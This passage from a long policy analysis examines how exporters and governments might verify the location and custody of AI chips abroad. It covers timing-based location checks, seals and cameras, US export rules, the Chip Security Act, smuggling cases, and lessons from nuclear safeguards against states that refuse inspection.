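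An owner can distort the estimate of a chip's location in several ways. Sending the reply by a long route makes the chip seem farther away. Avellar and Grunewald add that an owner could make it seem closer by using "dark fiber", private optical cable that carries no other traffic. This works if the verifier converts delays into distances using the speed of ordinary internet traffic. If the verifier has learned that a 10-millisecond reply usually means 500 kilometers, a direct cable could make a chip 1,000 kilometers away look half as far. The speed of light still limits the distance to 1,500 kilometers for that delay, but this limit is much less useful. Placing many servers near the locations of most concern would tighten it by shortening the delays.

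The more serious weakness is that an owner might extract the chip's key. If an owner sends a chip to China and a computer in Malaysia forwards the challenges to it, the extra travel time reveals the forwarding. But if the owner has extracted the key, the computer in Malaysia can sign the answers itself. The server would then correctly measure the distance to the key while the chip worked somewhere else. Because someone with physical access might be able to extract a key, Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* to identify the chip by characteristics of its hardware. Their early version recognized individual chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests. A national system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips, even when owners tried to imitate the fingerprints.

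An owner could also attack the trusted servers. Avellar and Grunewald warn that anyone who gains control of one can falsify its measurements directly, which matters if some of the servers must be located in a country whose government may side with the owner.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool also has practical gaps. Voltgrid News reports that the signed statements the tool depends on work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which leaves out the H100. Nvidia hasn't announced when foreign neoclouds must start using the tool or what will happen to those that refuse. Operators will hold the location data, and BIS will see it through audits. This gives honest operators a convenient way to show compliance, but it also lets dishonest ones see the evidence before inspectors do. Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

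### Watching the chips between visits

An inspection that finds every chip in place and unaltered reveals little about what happens after the inspector leaves. Seals, cameras and access records are meant to cover the time between inspections, so that the next inspector can rely partly on earlier findings.

If the servers were sealed, an inspector could check the seals instead of the chips. At one minute per seal, checking all 1,250 servers at a site with 10,000 chips would take about 21 hours. The inspector would not need to rely on a sample, and an owner who opened even one server would risk leaving a broken seal. The benefit depends on the quality of the seals and on the state of the chips when the verifier sealed the servers, because an intact seal would not reveal earlier alterations.

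Repairs cause most of the difficulty, because they often give technicians a good reason to break a seal. The verifier could require technicians to photograph the work, use a numbered replacement seal and keep every part they remove. It could also compare the door records with the camera footage and the repair log. Someone who entered the hall at night without a repair order would stand out, as would a repair that took six hours when similar ones took one. But if the operator runs all three systems, it can make their records match.

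Avellar and Grunewald propose a system of remote video inspection meant to deal with this. Each fixed camera would carry a cryptographic certificate in its hardware, so that the verifier could tell which device the footage came from. Each would also be in view of at least one other camera, which would show any interference with it. The footage would also carry the time and location. They found a commercial camera that has a security chip and digital certificates, but couldn't confirm that it records time and location in this way. The purpose-built cameras that nuclear inspectors use are not for sale.

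A newer problem is that an operator could replace the live picture with AI-generated video of a full and orderly server room. During a live session, the verifier can ask staff to do something unexpected, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack, but this doesn't help with a camera that runs unattended at night. Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding laser scanners that detect movement across a boundary, a technique from nuclear verification, so that an operator would have to fool two kinds of sensor at once. They still rate video below a visit, and CSET's team excluded video on security grounds.

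*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes two independent defenses against hidden clusters of AI chips. The first is custody records backed by cameras and protective enclosures, and the second is a server that stops working outside its permitted conditions. With both in place, an owner has to evade the cameras, for example by editing their footage, and also defeat the server's restrictions. Today's exported chips have at most the first defense.

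Cameras and seals help against alteration mainly by reducing the time the owner has alone with the chips. An attack that requires two days with a server on a laboratory bench is difficult to hide when the verifier's own cameras cover every rack, but an attack through the firmware might not show up in the footage.

### Is tracking practical, and would buyers accept it?

Nvidia has introduced a location-tracking tool that now covers more than 100,000 chips, so the claim that tracking can't work at all has become hard to defend. Joseph Hoefer's *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published in May 2025 before the tool was introduced, argued that tracking was not yet viable and risked doing more harm than good. The technical changes needed also look modest. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the chips already have the hardware to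 communicate with trusted servers and need only new firmware. It argues that even an insecure check would be worth having, because an early signal of suspicious activity would let BIS act faster and choose its targets better.

Doubts about coverage are harder to answer, because a check in Nvidia's firmware can only locate chips that run that firmware and are connected to a network. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recounts the allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, none of which Nvidia's check would have located.

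Critics also worry that tracking would make the chips less secure and reduce buyers' trust. Mark Dalton's commentary for the R Street Institute, *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), sums up the security objection in its subtitle, "Building an Attack Surface". An attack surface is the set of points where an intruder can try to get in, and a chip that has to answer outside servers gains one more. The risk depends on how much the new firmware can do. A function that only signs a random number and sends it back is less useful to an intruder than one that can also change the chip's settings.

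Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill's text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area. That answers the objection to the present bill, but foreign buyers may still wonder what will follow it, and some supporters of tracking have given them reason to. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, raises the possibility that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips in restricted locations, once chips have the mechanisms to allow it. A buyer who expects to use a chip for several years has to consider future firmware as well as the version it ships with.

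## How have export rules and site checks worked in foreign data centers?

In its rules for AI chips abroad, the United States has mostly tried to pick the right custodian. The rules specify who may buy or rent the chips and, less often, how the operator must guard the building. None of the main rules so far requires chips that can withstand attacks by their owner. Since September 2024 the United States has introduced five sets of terms, one of which it never enforced.

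### Approving a data center before the chips arrive

In October 2024 BIS opened its validated end-user program to data centers. The program already let US exporters ship certain goods to vetted foreign companies without applying for a license each time. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2024) explains that a data center can apply if it is outside China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. An approval covers listed items for a named operator at a listed address, so it would not cover chips sent to another of the operator's buildings.

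On paper, this program lets BIS require more of a custodian than any of the later rules do. According to BIS, the operator may have to accept on-site compliance reviews, commit to extensive physical and network security, and report on its operations. The host government may also have to give assurances. The trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host would have to promise to keep the technology "safe and secure". That promise is useful because an operator's consent to an inspection achieves little if the state refuses the inspectors a visa. But BIS says only that it may impose most of these conditions, so a site's protection depends on the terms BIS sets for each operator.

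BIS issued the next set of terms, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for vetted operators. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get a single "universal" authorization to build data centers anywhere except in arms-embargoed countries, and companies from most other places could apply for a "national" one. The rule therefore judged a custodian largely by where it was headquartered.

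The rule also included baseline security duties for vetted operators, due to take effect on January 15, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. Those duties never took effect. After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The broadest US attempt to set security standards for foreign data centers therefore produced no evidence of whether such standards work.

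### The Gulf approvals

With the diffusion rule shelved, the Trump administration negotiated directly with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. When the United States and the Emirates announced the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate its data centers, although the Emirati company G42 would build the site. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, each for up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

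The department's announcement described those requirements only in general terms and did not say who could inspect the sites, so outsiders can't judge how strict the approvals are. An American operator in Abu Dhabi would at least keep the chips out of the custody of the host state's own company. The arrangement at Humain offers less protection, because Humain runs its own sites and its staff can reach the chips even if its unnamed American customer is trustworthy.

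### Chips sold into China

In January 2026 the administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau, where US inspectors are least able to visit customers. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency began reviewing applications for these sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

The rule limits a chip's "total processing performance" (TPP) to 21,000. TPP is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 computes about as fast as the H100, at 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

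A Chinese company may own and run the chips, as long as the buyer and its remote users are not military, intelligence or otherwise prohibited parties. The exporter must obtain a description of how the buyer screens its customers. It must also list any intended remote users who are located, or have a parent company, in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on models trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees.

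The exporter only has to describe the buyer's existing physical security. The rule sets no minimum standard and requires no on-site inspection. BIS promises to routinely confirm the exporter's statements by "any methods it deems appropriate", which could include a visit if China agreed to one.

The only guaranteed examination of the hardware happens before export. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test each shipment there to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter declared, though it may test a representative sample instead of every chip. The laboratory could also record the chips' identity keys or fit tamper-evident seals, but the rule doesn't require either. Shipments also pass through the United States so that the government can collect a 25 percent tariff, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

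BIS can check some of the conditions without inspecting sites abroad. For example, it can use sales records to verify that the computing power of a product's sales to China is no more than half that of its sales to US customers. The conditions on who uses the chips are much harder to check, because buyers can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide who benefits from them. The institute also points to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which makes the distinction between commercial and military users less clear.

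The institute cites an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, although Beijing has reportedly been selective about approving imports. BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year. If 100 applications covered a million chips, each would cover about 10,000 on average. A hundred recipients would be few enough for inspectors to visit, so the main obstacle is getting access. Nvidia's location tool can't substitute for site visits yet, because its signed statements don't cover the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200.

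### Following the customer

None of these terms dealt fully with rental. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. A company that could not legally buy a chip could therefore often rent one in another country. In guidance published in May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a license to supply a company with a Chinese parent, even if the company was outside China. This requirement depended on who owned the buyer, so it did not cover a Malaysian operator with Chinese tenants.

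The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed such tenants in a rule it issued on November 16, 2026, which took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips are going to a data center, in any country, that will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The rule also covers those companies' subsidiaries. If a data center takes on these customers only after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must get the license. Operators that already serve them must get one by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

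"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H200s at about 15,800 TPP each. That is about a twentieth of the 16,000-chip cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data center or to "linked" ones, sites that share work over a network as one unit.

A customer could try to stay under the limit by renting 7,000 H200s from ten unrelated providers, 700 from each. If the customer connected the chips for a single training run, BIS might treat the sites as linked, but each provider would see only its own tenth. Members of the Institute for Security and Technology's working group had anticipated this in February, noting that if a customer can spread a job over ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower. A lower threshold would bring many more ordinary customers under scrutiny.

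The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The same chips can run video recommendations during the day and train a language model at night. Enforcing the exemption requires knowing which jobs the chips ran, and the operator keeps those records.

The rule lists Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as higher diversion risks. BIS's summary of the rule mentions no security standard for the data center building and no right of inspection, in those countries or elsewhere. BIS could still add either to an individual license. The terms may also change, since the public can comment until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable".

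| Terms | Who may own and run the site | Who may inspect | Security of the site | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validated end-user program, 2024 | A vetted operator at a listed address, outside arms-embargoed countries | US officials, where the approval provides for it | Physical and network commitments, set for each operator | Opened October 2024 |
| Diffusion rule, 2025 | Vetted operators, with the easiest terms for US and allied companies | Nobody ever did under this rule | Baseline duties due in January 2026 | Never enforced; rescinded November 2026 |
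| Gulf approvals, 2025 | G42 and Humain, with American operators planned in Abu Dhabi | Not announced | Announced only in general terms | Approved November 2025 |
| H200 sales, 2026 | A permitted buyer in China or Macau | BIS may use any method, but no visit is compulsory | The exporter describes it; no minimum | In effect since January 15, 2026 |
| Remote access rule, 2026 | A licensed operator; US-headquartered companies are exempt in the five countries | No general provision in BIS's summary | No general standard in BIS's summary | In effect since November 19, 2026 |

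### What the Chip Security Act would add

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking after delivery, which the rules above mostly leave to BIS's discretion. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would require a "chip security mechanism" that makes it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern. The bill qualifies this requirement with "to the maximum extent practicable" and limits the Commerce Department to techniques that are feasible at the time.

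Rehman counts about four ways to comply, including on-site audits. Any one of them would be enough, and the Commerce Department chooses among them, so it could require location checks based on timing without ever sending an inspector.

If the department chose visits, they would have to be "periodic" but could be announced in advance, so an audit on the first Monday of every quarter would be enough. The bill also accepts "inventories" and leaves open who carries them out. If the department accepted a count by the operator's own staff, the evidence would come from the party under suspicion. The department's regulations could close both gaps by requiring random visits from outside auditors.

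Two other provisions are relevant to an owner who attacks its chips. Within a year of enactment, the department must issue a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip has not been diverted. Evidence of tampering, including attempts to disable or spoof the mechanism, would also have to be reported to BIS. The operator would therefore have to report a chip that stopped responding, even if no one asked about it. But the operator's staff are usually the first to see signs of tampering in a data center, and an operator that had ordered the tampering would be unlikely to report it.

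The second provision would allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. The record would give inspectors the independent list they need for random samples, and Rehman regards making it optional as a mistake.

The department would have two years to assess more advanced hardware mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. If Congress enacted the bill in December 2026, the basic mechanism would be due by December 2027, and anything stronger might not arrive until December 2030. Rehman points out that the May 2025 version allowed 180 days for the basic requirement and one year for the assessment, and attributes the longer deadlines to industry pressure.

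Congress has not yet passed the Chip Security Act. Its supporters have been trying to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July on a move to add three export-control measures, apparently including this one, to the defense bill. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. In mid-November the Chip Security Act was still under negotiation, with a final text expected in December.

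The latest sign is favorable. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China that committee members want in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The item doesn't name the Chip Security Act, so it's unclear whether the group includes it.

Even if the act passes, its value will depend on what the government wants to prevent. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) that location checks make sense as policy only while the United States cares about restricting China's access to chips. Washington has since allowed H200 sales to China, so an H200 found there may be licensed, and its location alone no longer proves a violation.

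### How chips have reached China

Smugglers moved chips to China on a large scale while these rules were changing. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced AI chips in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers as of early 2026. The January rule might allow the sale of more than twice that many H200s, so if Beijing let them in, legal sales with weak conditions on custody could supply more chips than smuggling did.

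The estimate is uncertain because it has to include smuggling that nobody has detected. US indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten schemes, which set a minimum. Researchers at CNAS and the research institute Epoch AI used statistical models to estimate the rest. The total depends on what share of smuggling the known cases represent. It would be twice the known figure if they were half of all smuggling, and ten times the known figure if they were a tenth.

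Public documents can confirm only a small part of this traffic. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the Washington research group C4ADS, draws on Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company registers. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. They bought the chips from companies without credentials, as part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars. Most buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defense industry.

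Kondi also identified 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of $268,000 each. At the universities' average price, that would buy a little more than eight chips per shipment, or about 440 in all. The two sets of records together therefore account for roughly 500 chips, about 0.1 percent of the 450,000 in the estimate. Kondi considers the findings almost certainly an undercount, since they include only chips that the documents explicitly name.

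Other cases are larger. Erich Grunewald, a researcher who has proposed verification methods with Avellar, told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at once. Typically, a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and sends them on to China. The shell company then disappears. The Financial Times reported that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips.

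Smuggling of this kind typically happens in transit. The chips may never enter the large, audited data center that the case for custody relies on, or may stay only until an inspector has left. The 450,000 chips are therefore evidence of how many can go missing before a trustworthy custodian takes charge of them, not evidence that audited data centers fail to hold their chips. An exporter that counts chips only at approved sites will miss those that never arrive, unless it compares the count with the quantity shipped.

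### Staged inspections and scarce inspectors

Inspectors visited in two of the known cases, and the smugglers had prepared for them. The Malaysian shell company showed them real chips, then moved the chips afterward. The Super Micro defendants allegedly showed them replicas. Prosecutors still have to prove the Super Micro allegations in court.

Catching both deceptions would have taken two different checks. A second visit, at a time the company couldn't predict, would probably have exposed the Malaysian scheme, because the racks would have been empty. That visit might have missed the replicas, which could have stayed in place for years, but an inspector could have found them on the first visit by testing whether a few servers worked.

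BIS has few people to do either. Aarne and Grunewald's plan implies 840 visits a year for each million AI chips, which is more than half of the roughly 1,500 end-use checks that BIS makes for all goods. A single BIS export control officer covers Southeast Asia and Australasia, including four of the five countries that the November rule singles out for a higher risk of diversion. Even one inspection every working day would let that officer make only about 250 a year, with no time left for other goods, travel or follow-up.

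Besides site visits, BIS uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips and companies' own disclosures to find smugglers, according to Jacob Feldgoise, the CSET researcher whom Tavenner interviewed. He thinks the realistic aim is to break up large smuggling rings, since no enforcement could stop every shipment. By that standard, the indictments are a partial success. But occasional prosecutions are not enough for an exporter that relies on custody to keep a limit in force, because a chip can run for years before a case reaches court.

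### When the chips stay and the customer is the problem

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the most prominent case in which a site check may test for the wrong thing. Bloomberg and The New York Times reported that it was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. Kondi puts its imports at $4.6 billion between 2022 and 2025, and found that its ownership is complicated and that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, with some of the chips possibly sent to China.

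Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press in November that Megaspeed is under suspicion of diverting chips (*AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*). Nvidia said in 2025 that it had visited several of Megaspeed's sites and found no reason to believe the company had diverted its products. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its inspectors may have been right about what they saw.

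An inspector who finds the chips in place learns only where they are. Suppose an operator in Malaysia has 10,000 chips, all present and unaltered, and rents 8,000 of them to a Chinese AI company for six months. The customer gets about 35 million chip-hours, compared with the 21 million or so that Meta's 16,000 chips provided in the 54 days of Llama 3 training described earlier. An inspector could examine every chip and find nothing wrong while the customer was training a model that the export controls were meant to prevent.

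Until November 2026, this would often have been legal. The operator would not have needed to deceive anyone, because its license terms covered the chips and not the computing power. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to treat remote access more like physical shipments. The rule closes much of the legal gap, but finding out who the customer is remains a practical problem.

A restricted company can rent chips through an intermediary, and the Institute for Security and Technology cites reports that users linked to China have done so. The operator would then see a paying customer in Singapore or Dubai. The November rule requires the operator to check the customer's direct and indirect ownership. Yet outside investigators with company registers in several countries still can't say for certain who owns Megaspeed, a major importer. A small company that exists only to rent chips would be harder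 to trace, and an operator that wants its business has little reason to investigate thoroughly.

Cloud companies have an advantage over chip sellers because they already meter each customer's use for billing. A provider that wanted to enforce the rule could notice a new customer renting 700 chips around the clock and ask questions. But an auditor can rely on the bills only if the operator keeps honest records.

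If rental rules tighten, the institute expects some companies that lose access to rented chips to try to buy them instead, which could increase smuggling. Making H200s easier to buy in China would reduce demand for rental abroad. Officials who see fewer Chinese tenants after February 2027 will therefore need to check whether those companies are getting chips another way.

### Has anyone physically broken a limit on an AI chip?

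There appears to be no publicly known case in which an owner physically defeated a governance mechanism on an AI chip to escape an export limit. The closest examples are the attestations that researchers forged in 2025 to test the technology.

The lack of cases of owners attacking their chips is weak evidence that the hardware is strong, since it has hardly been tested. Most exported chips have nothing that stops them from working in the wrong country or for the wrong customer, so smuggled chips could go into a new server without an attack. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence only reports on chips, and an owner who wants to avoid it may find it easier to disconnect the chips than to attack them.

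A rough calculation shows how little the lack of public cases should change anyone's opinion of the current mechanisms. Suppose they are equally likely to be weak or strong. Suppose also that, if they are weak, there is a 10 percent chance that an owner has already had reason to break one, and a 20 percent chance that the public would have heard about it. Weak mechanisms would then have only a 2 percent chance of having produced a public case by now, so hearing of none should lower the estimated chance that they are weak from 50 percent to about 49.5 percent.

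The 20 percent may be too high. Unlike a hobbyist who breaks a console and often wants credit for it, an owner who breaks an export limit has reason to keep it secret, so that the chips keep working and the next shipment arrives. The public might learn of the break only through a defector, an intelligence leak or a careful inspection. For now, smugglers who can use a shell company, a false label or a rented server have little reason to pay for a laboratory to attack the chips.

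## What protection is left when the host state is the adversary?

A host state may already have a hardware laboratory, which a smuggler would have little use for. The state also writes the law that applies inside the data center, issues visas and commands the police. An exporter that suspects a private operator can hope the host state will force the operator to give access to the data center, but nobody in the country can overrule the state if it is the adversary.

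### What a state can do that an operator can't

A company that wants to attack its own chips needs employees who agree to help and keep quiet, but a state can order them to. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires citizens and organizations to assist intelligence work and keep it secret. An engineer under such an order might have to help without telling their employer, so an attack could happen even at a site with honest managers.

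The state also decides whether inspectors get in. It can refuse them visas, hold them up at the airport or declare a building a military site. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that states may keep large numbers of AI chips in sensitive military data centers and refuse to include them in any tracking. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, think a census could find nearly all existing AI chips but could hardly prove that there are no secret government data centers, partly because governments may be able to make companies falsify their records.

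The state's most drastic power is to seize the site, and a trusted foreign operator has no defense against that. In July 2023 Russia put the local businesses of the French food company Danone and the Danish brewer Carlsberg under a state agency's temporary management. A government could take over a data center in the same way. The American operators planned for the Abu Dhabi campus would keep the chips away from a local company's staff, but not from the Emirati police if relations broke down.

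A foreign operator that expects a seizure can delete its customers' models, revoke the servers' certificates and lock its management software. But it can't take thousands of servers with it, and today's chips will run other software once the state's engineers install it.

### A state that wants to stay undetected

Most states that import AI chips want to buy more of them, which gives them a reason to hide any cheating. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) applies Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary to these states. Even a state with the best hackers in the world fails if a single check exposes it. As with a private owner, the threat of discovery deters the state if the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the gain from cheating.

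If one chip in a hundred is altered, and an inspector would recognize only one in ten of those, checking 300 chips gives about a 26 percent chance of detection. To be deterred, a state that expects to gain $1 billion would have to expect to lose about $3.8 billion if caught ($1 billion ÷ 0.26). If the altered chips stay in place through four independent inspections, the chance of detection rises to about 70 percent, and a loss of $1.4 billion is enough.

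The threat of a trade penalty deters some host states more than others. A state that buys all its chips from American companies could lose its whole supply. A state with its own chip factories would lose less, and it may value a military advantage more than anything a trade penalty could take away. The exporter may also hesitate to punish an ally, especially when the exporter's own companies would lose the sales.

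The host state can lower the chance of detection because it controls the border. It knows from visa applications when inspectors are coming, and with enough notice it can swap every altered chip for a clean one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) addresses this problem in its Additional Protocol, a stricter set of inspection rules that states can accept. A state that accepts them must give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so a new visit doesn't need a new application. An exporter could ask for the same visa terms before it ships any chips.

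### Telling a fault from a violation

Detection deters a state only if other governments believe the inspectors found cheating. A chip that fails a check may have been altered or may just be broken. Suppose that one host state in twenty is cheating, and that an inspection exposes a cheat 26 percent of the time. Suppose also that 10 percent of all inspections turn up something odd for innocent reasons, such as a mislabeled server. About 33 percent of inspections in cheating states would then raise an alarm, compared with 10 percent in honest ones. Because honest states are much more common, only about 15 percent of the alarms would come from cheating states.

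Few governments would end a large trade relationship on those odds, and a cheating state can count on that. If it expects to explain away half of the cases in which inspectors catch it, the effective chance of detection falls from 26 to 13 percent. To deter cheating, the loss from punishment then has to be nearly eight times the gain. Punishing every anomaly isn't a solution either, because honest states would soon abandon the arrangement.

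Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are common and what causes them. The two sides would also agree on a series of steps, each requiring the host to disclose more, that ends in a finding of either error or intent. A state could refuse to take the next step, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that other states could then presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the agreement could define refusal as a violation.

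A state can also exploit ordinary losses. Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government lets some of its chips disappear into a secret data center and blames theft or bad record-keeping. The excuse is believable only if chips do sometimes go missing. Aarne and Petrie would therefore send every failed device to a trusted facility for destruction. Devices would also log every loss of power, and the owner would have to explain each one.

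### How nuclear inspectors watch a state

Nuclear safeguards are the closest precedent, because the state itself often owns the material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree to let the IAEA check that they don't divert nuclear material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the agency's model inspection agreement dates only from the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. Arms control agreements of that period relied on satellites, seismographs and spies, which don't require the other side's permission.

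The state first declares how much material it has and where. Inspectors count the items and measure a sample. They put seals on containers that should stay shut and install cameras where material could move. Each seal has marks that the agency records beforehand, so a replacement won't match. Inspectors return on a schedule and also make some random visits at short notice. The seals, cameras and visits give the agency what it calls "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where the material has been.

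The stated aim of IAEA safeguards is to detect the diversion of nuclear material in a timely way and to deter it through the risk of early detection. They are not meant to physically stop a state. "Timely" means that other governments should find out before the state can turn the material into a bomb. The IAEA therefore inspects more often when the material is closer to being usable in a bomb. Its guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, which needs little further processing.

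### North Korea and Iran

North Korea showed how little the system can do against an open breach. In December 2002 it removed the IAEA's seals and disabled the agency's cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, then expelled the inspectors at the end of the month. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty. Other governments knew all this almost at once, so detection had worked. But North Korea still extracted plutonium from spent reactor fuel and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009 and carried out a second test the next month.

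Iran reduced international inspectors' access to its nuclear program in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. In June 2022 it removed 27 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras, and in September 2023 it barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. Each step left the agency knowing less about the program, but none ended inspections, so other governments had no obvious moment to respond. A country that imports AI chips could reduce access the same way, by denying one inspector a visa and then closing one data-center hall for repairs.

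In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran has not let inspectors into the damaged sites since, and the UN nuclear agency has inspected only the Bushehr power plant. In November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the country was under military threat, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). The last figure for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent is 440.9 kilograms, which could be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The agency has missed about 17 monthly checks of this material. It also doesn't know exactly where at Isfahan to find an enrichment plant that Iran declared just before the attacks.

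Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported in October that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called access "Iran's legal obligation". A month later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge about the uranium stockpile for a year and a half, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The strikes had destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but nobody outside Iran could say for certain what had happened to the uranium.

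A gap like this would cause similar trouble with AI chips. Inspectors who return after a year can count the chips in an afternoon or two, but they can no longer assume that a chip they once found intact is still unaltered. Examining all 10,000 chips at a site would take one inspector more than 800 hours at five minutes each.

### Where the comparison with uranium fails

The biggest difference from the nuclear case is how soon the seized goods become useful. North Korea took nearly four years to get from expelling inspectors to its first nuclear test. A seized data center comes with power, cooling and working servers, so it could be running the state's own software within days. Meta reports that its largest Llama 3 model took about 30.8 million chip-hours to train, so a state that seized 16,000 H100s could in principle repeat the run in about 80 days. Even with monthly inspections, which are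 frequent by nuclear standards, more than a third of that run could be finished before inspectors arrived.

Chips also lose their value faster than nuclear material. Plutonium from 2002 is still usable in a weapon today, whereas an AI chip stays useful for frontier work for only about three or four years after its successor's launch. A state that seizes a data center gains computing power at first but then falls behind unless it can buy or make newer chips. The threat to stop deliveries is therefore stronger for chips than for uranium. It works best against states that plan for the long term and least well against a state that urgently wants a single model.

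Inspectors can sometimes find traces of uranium years after a state has moved it, because enrichment leaves particles that they can collect with a cloth. A finished training run leaves no comparable residue on a chip. The trained model is a file that people can copy, and Barnett considers it potentially infeasible to prove that a state has deleted every copy. A model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may run on a single cluster of only a few, so a state could return the seized chips and still use the model.

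A container of uranium can stay sealed for years, but technicians have to open servers regularly. A chip inspector would therefore see many more broken seals than a nuclear inspector does, and nearly all of them would have an innocent explanation.

### What can still stop a seized chip

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven rely on on-site inspectors, four include a kill-switch, and three include licenses that the chip's firmware checks. Only the kill-switch and the licenses could keep working after the inspectors have left, and the chips now in foreign data centers have neither.

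A license limits how much computing the state gets. Suppose each chip needs a new license every 30 days, and a state seizes 10,000 chips just after a renewal. It could use them for at most 7.2 million chip-hours, less than a quarter of what the largest Llama 3 model took to train. With daily licenses, it would get no more than 240,000. Short licenses are riskier for honest customers, though, because a network failure of a day or two could shut down the whole site. The state's laboratories could also work openly on defeating the licensing circuits, with as many people as the state liked, and the license would protect the chips only until they succeeded.

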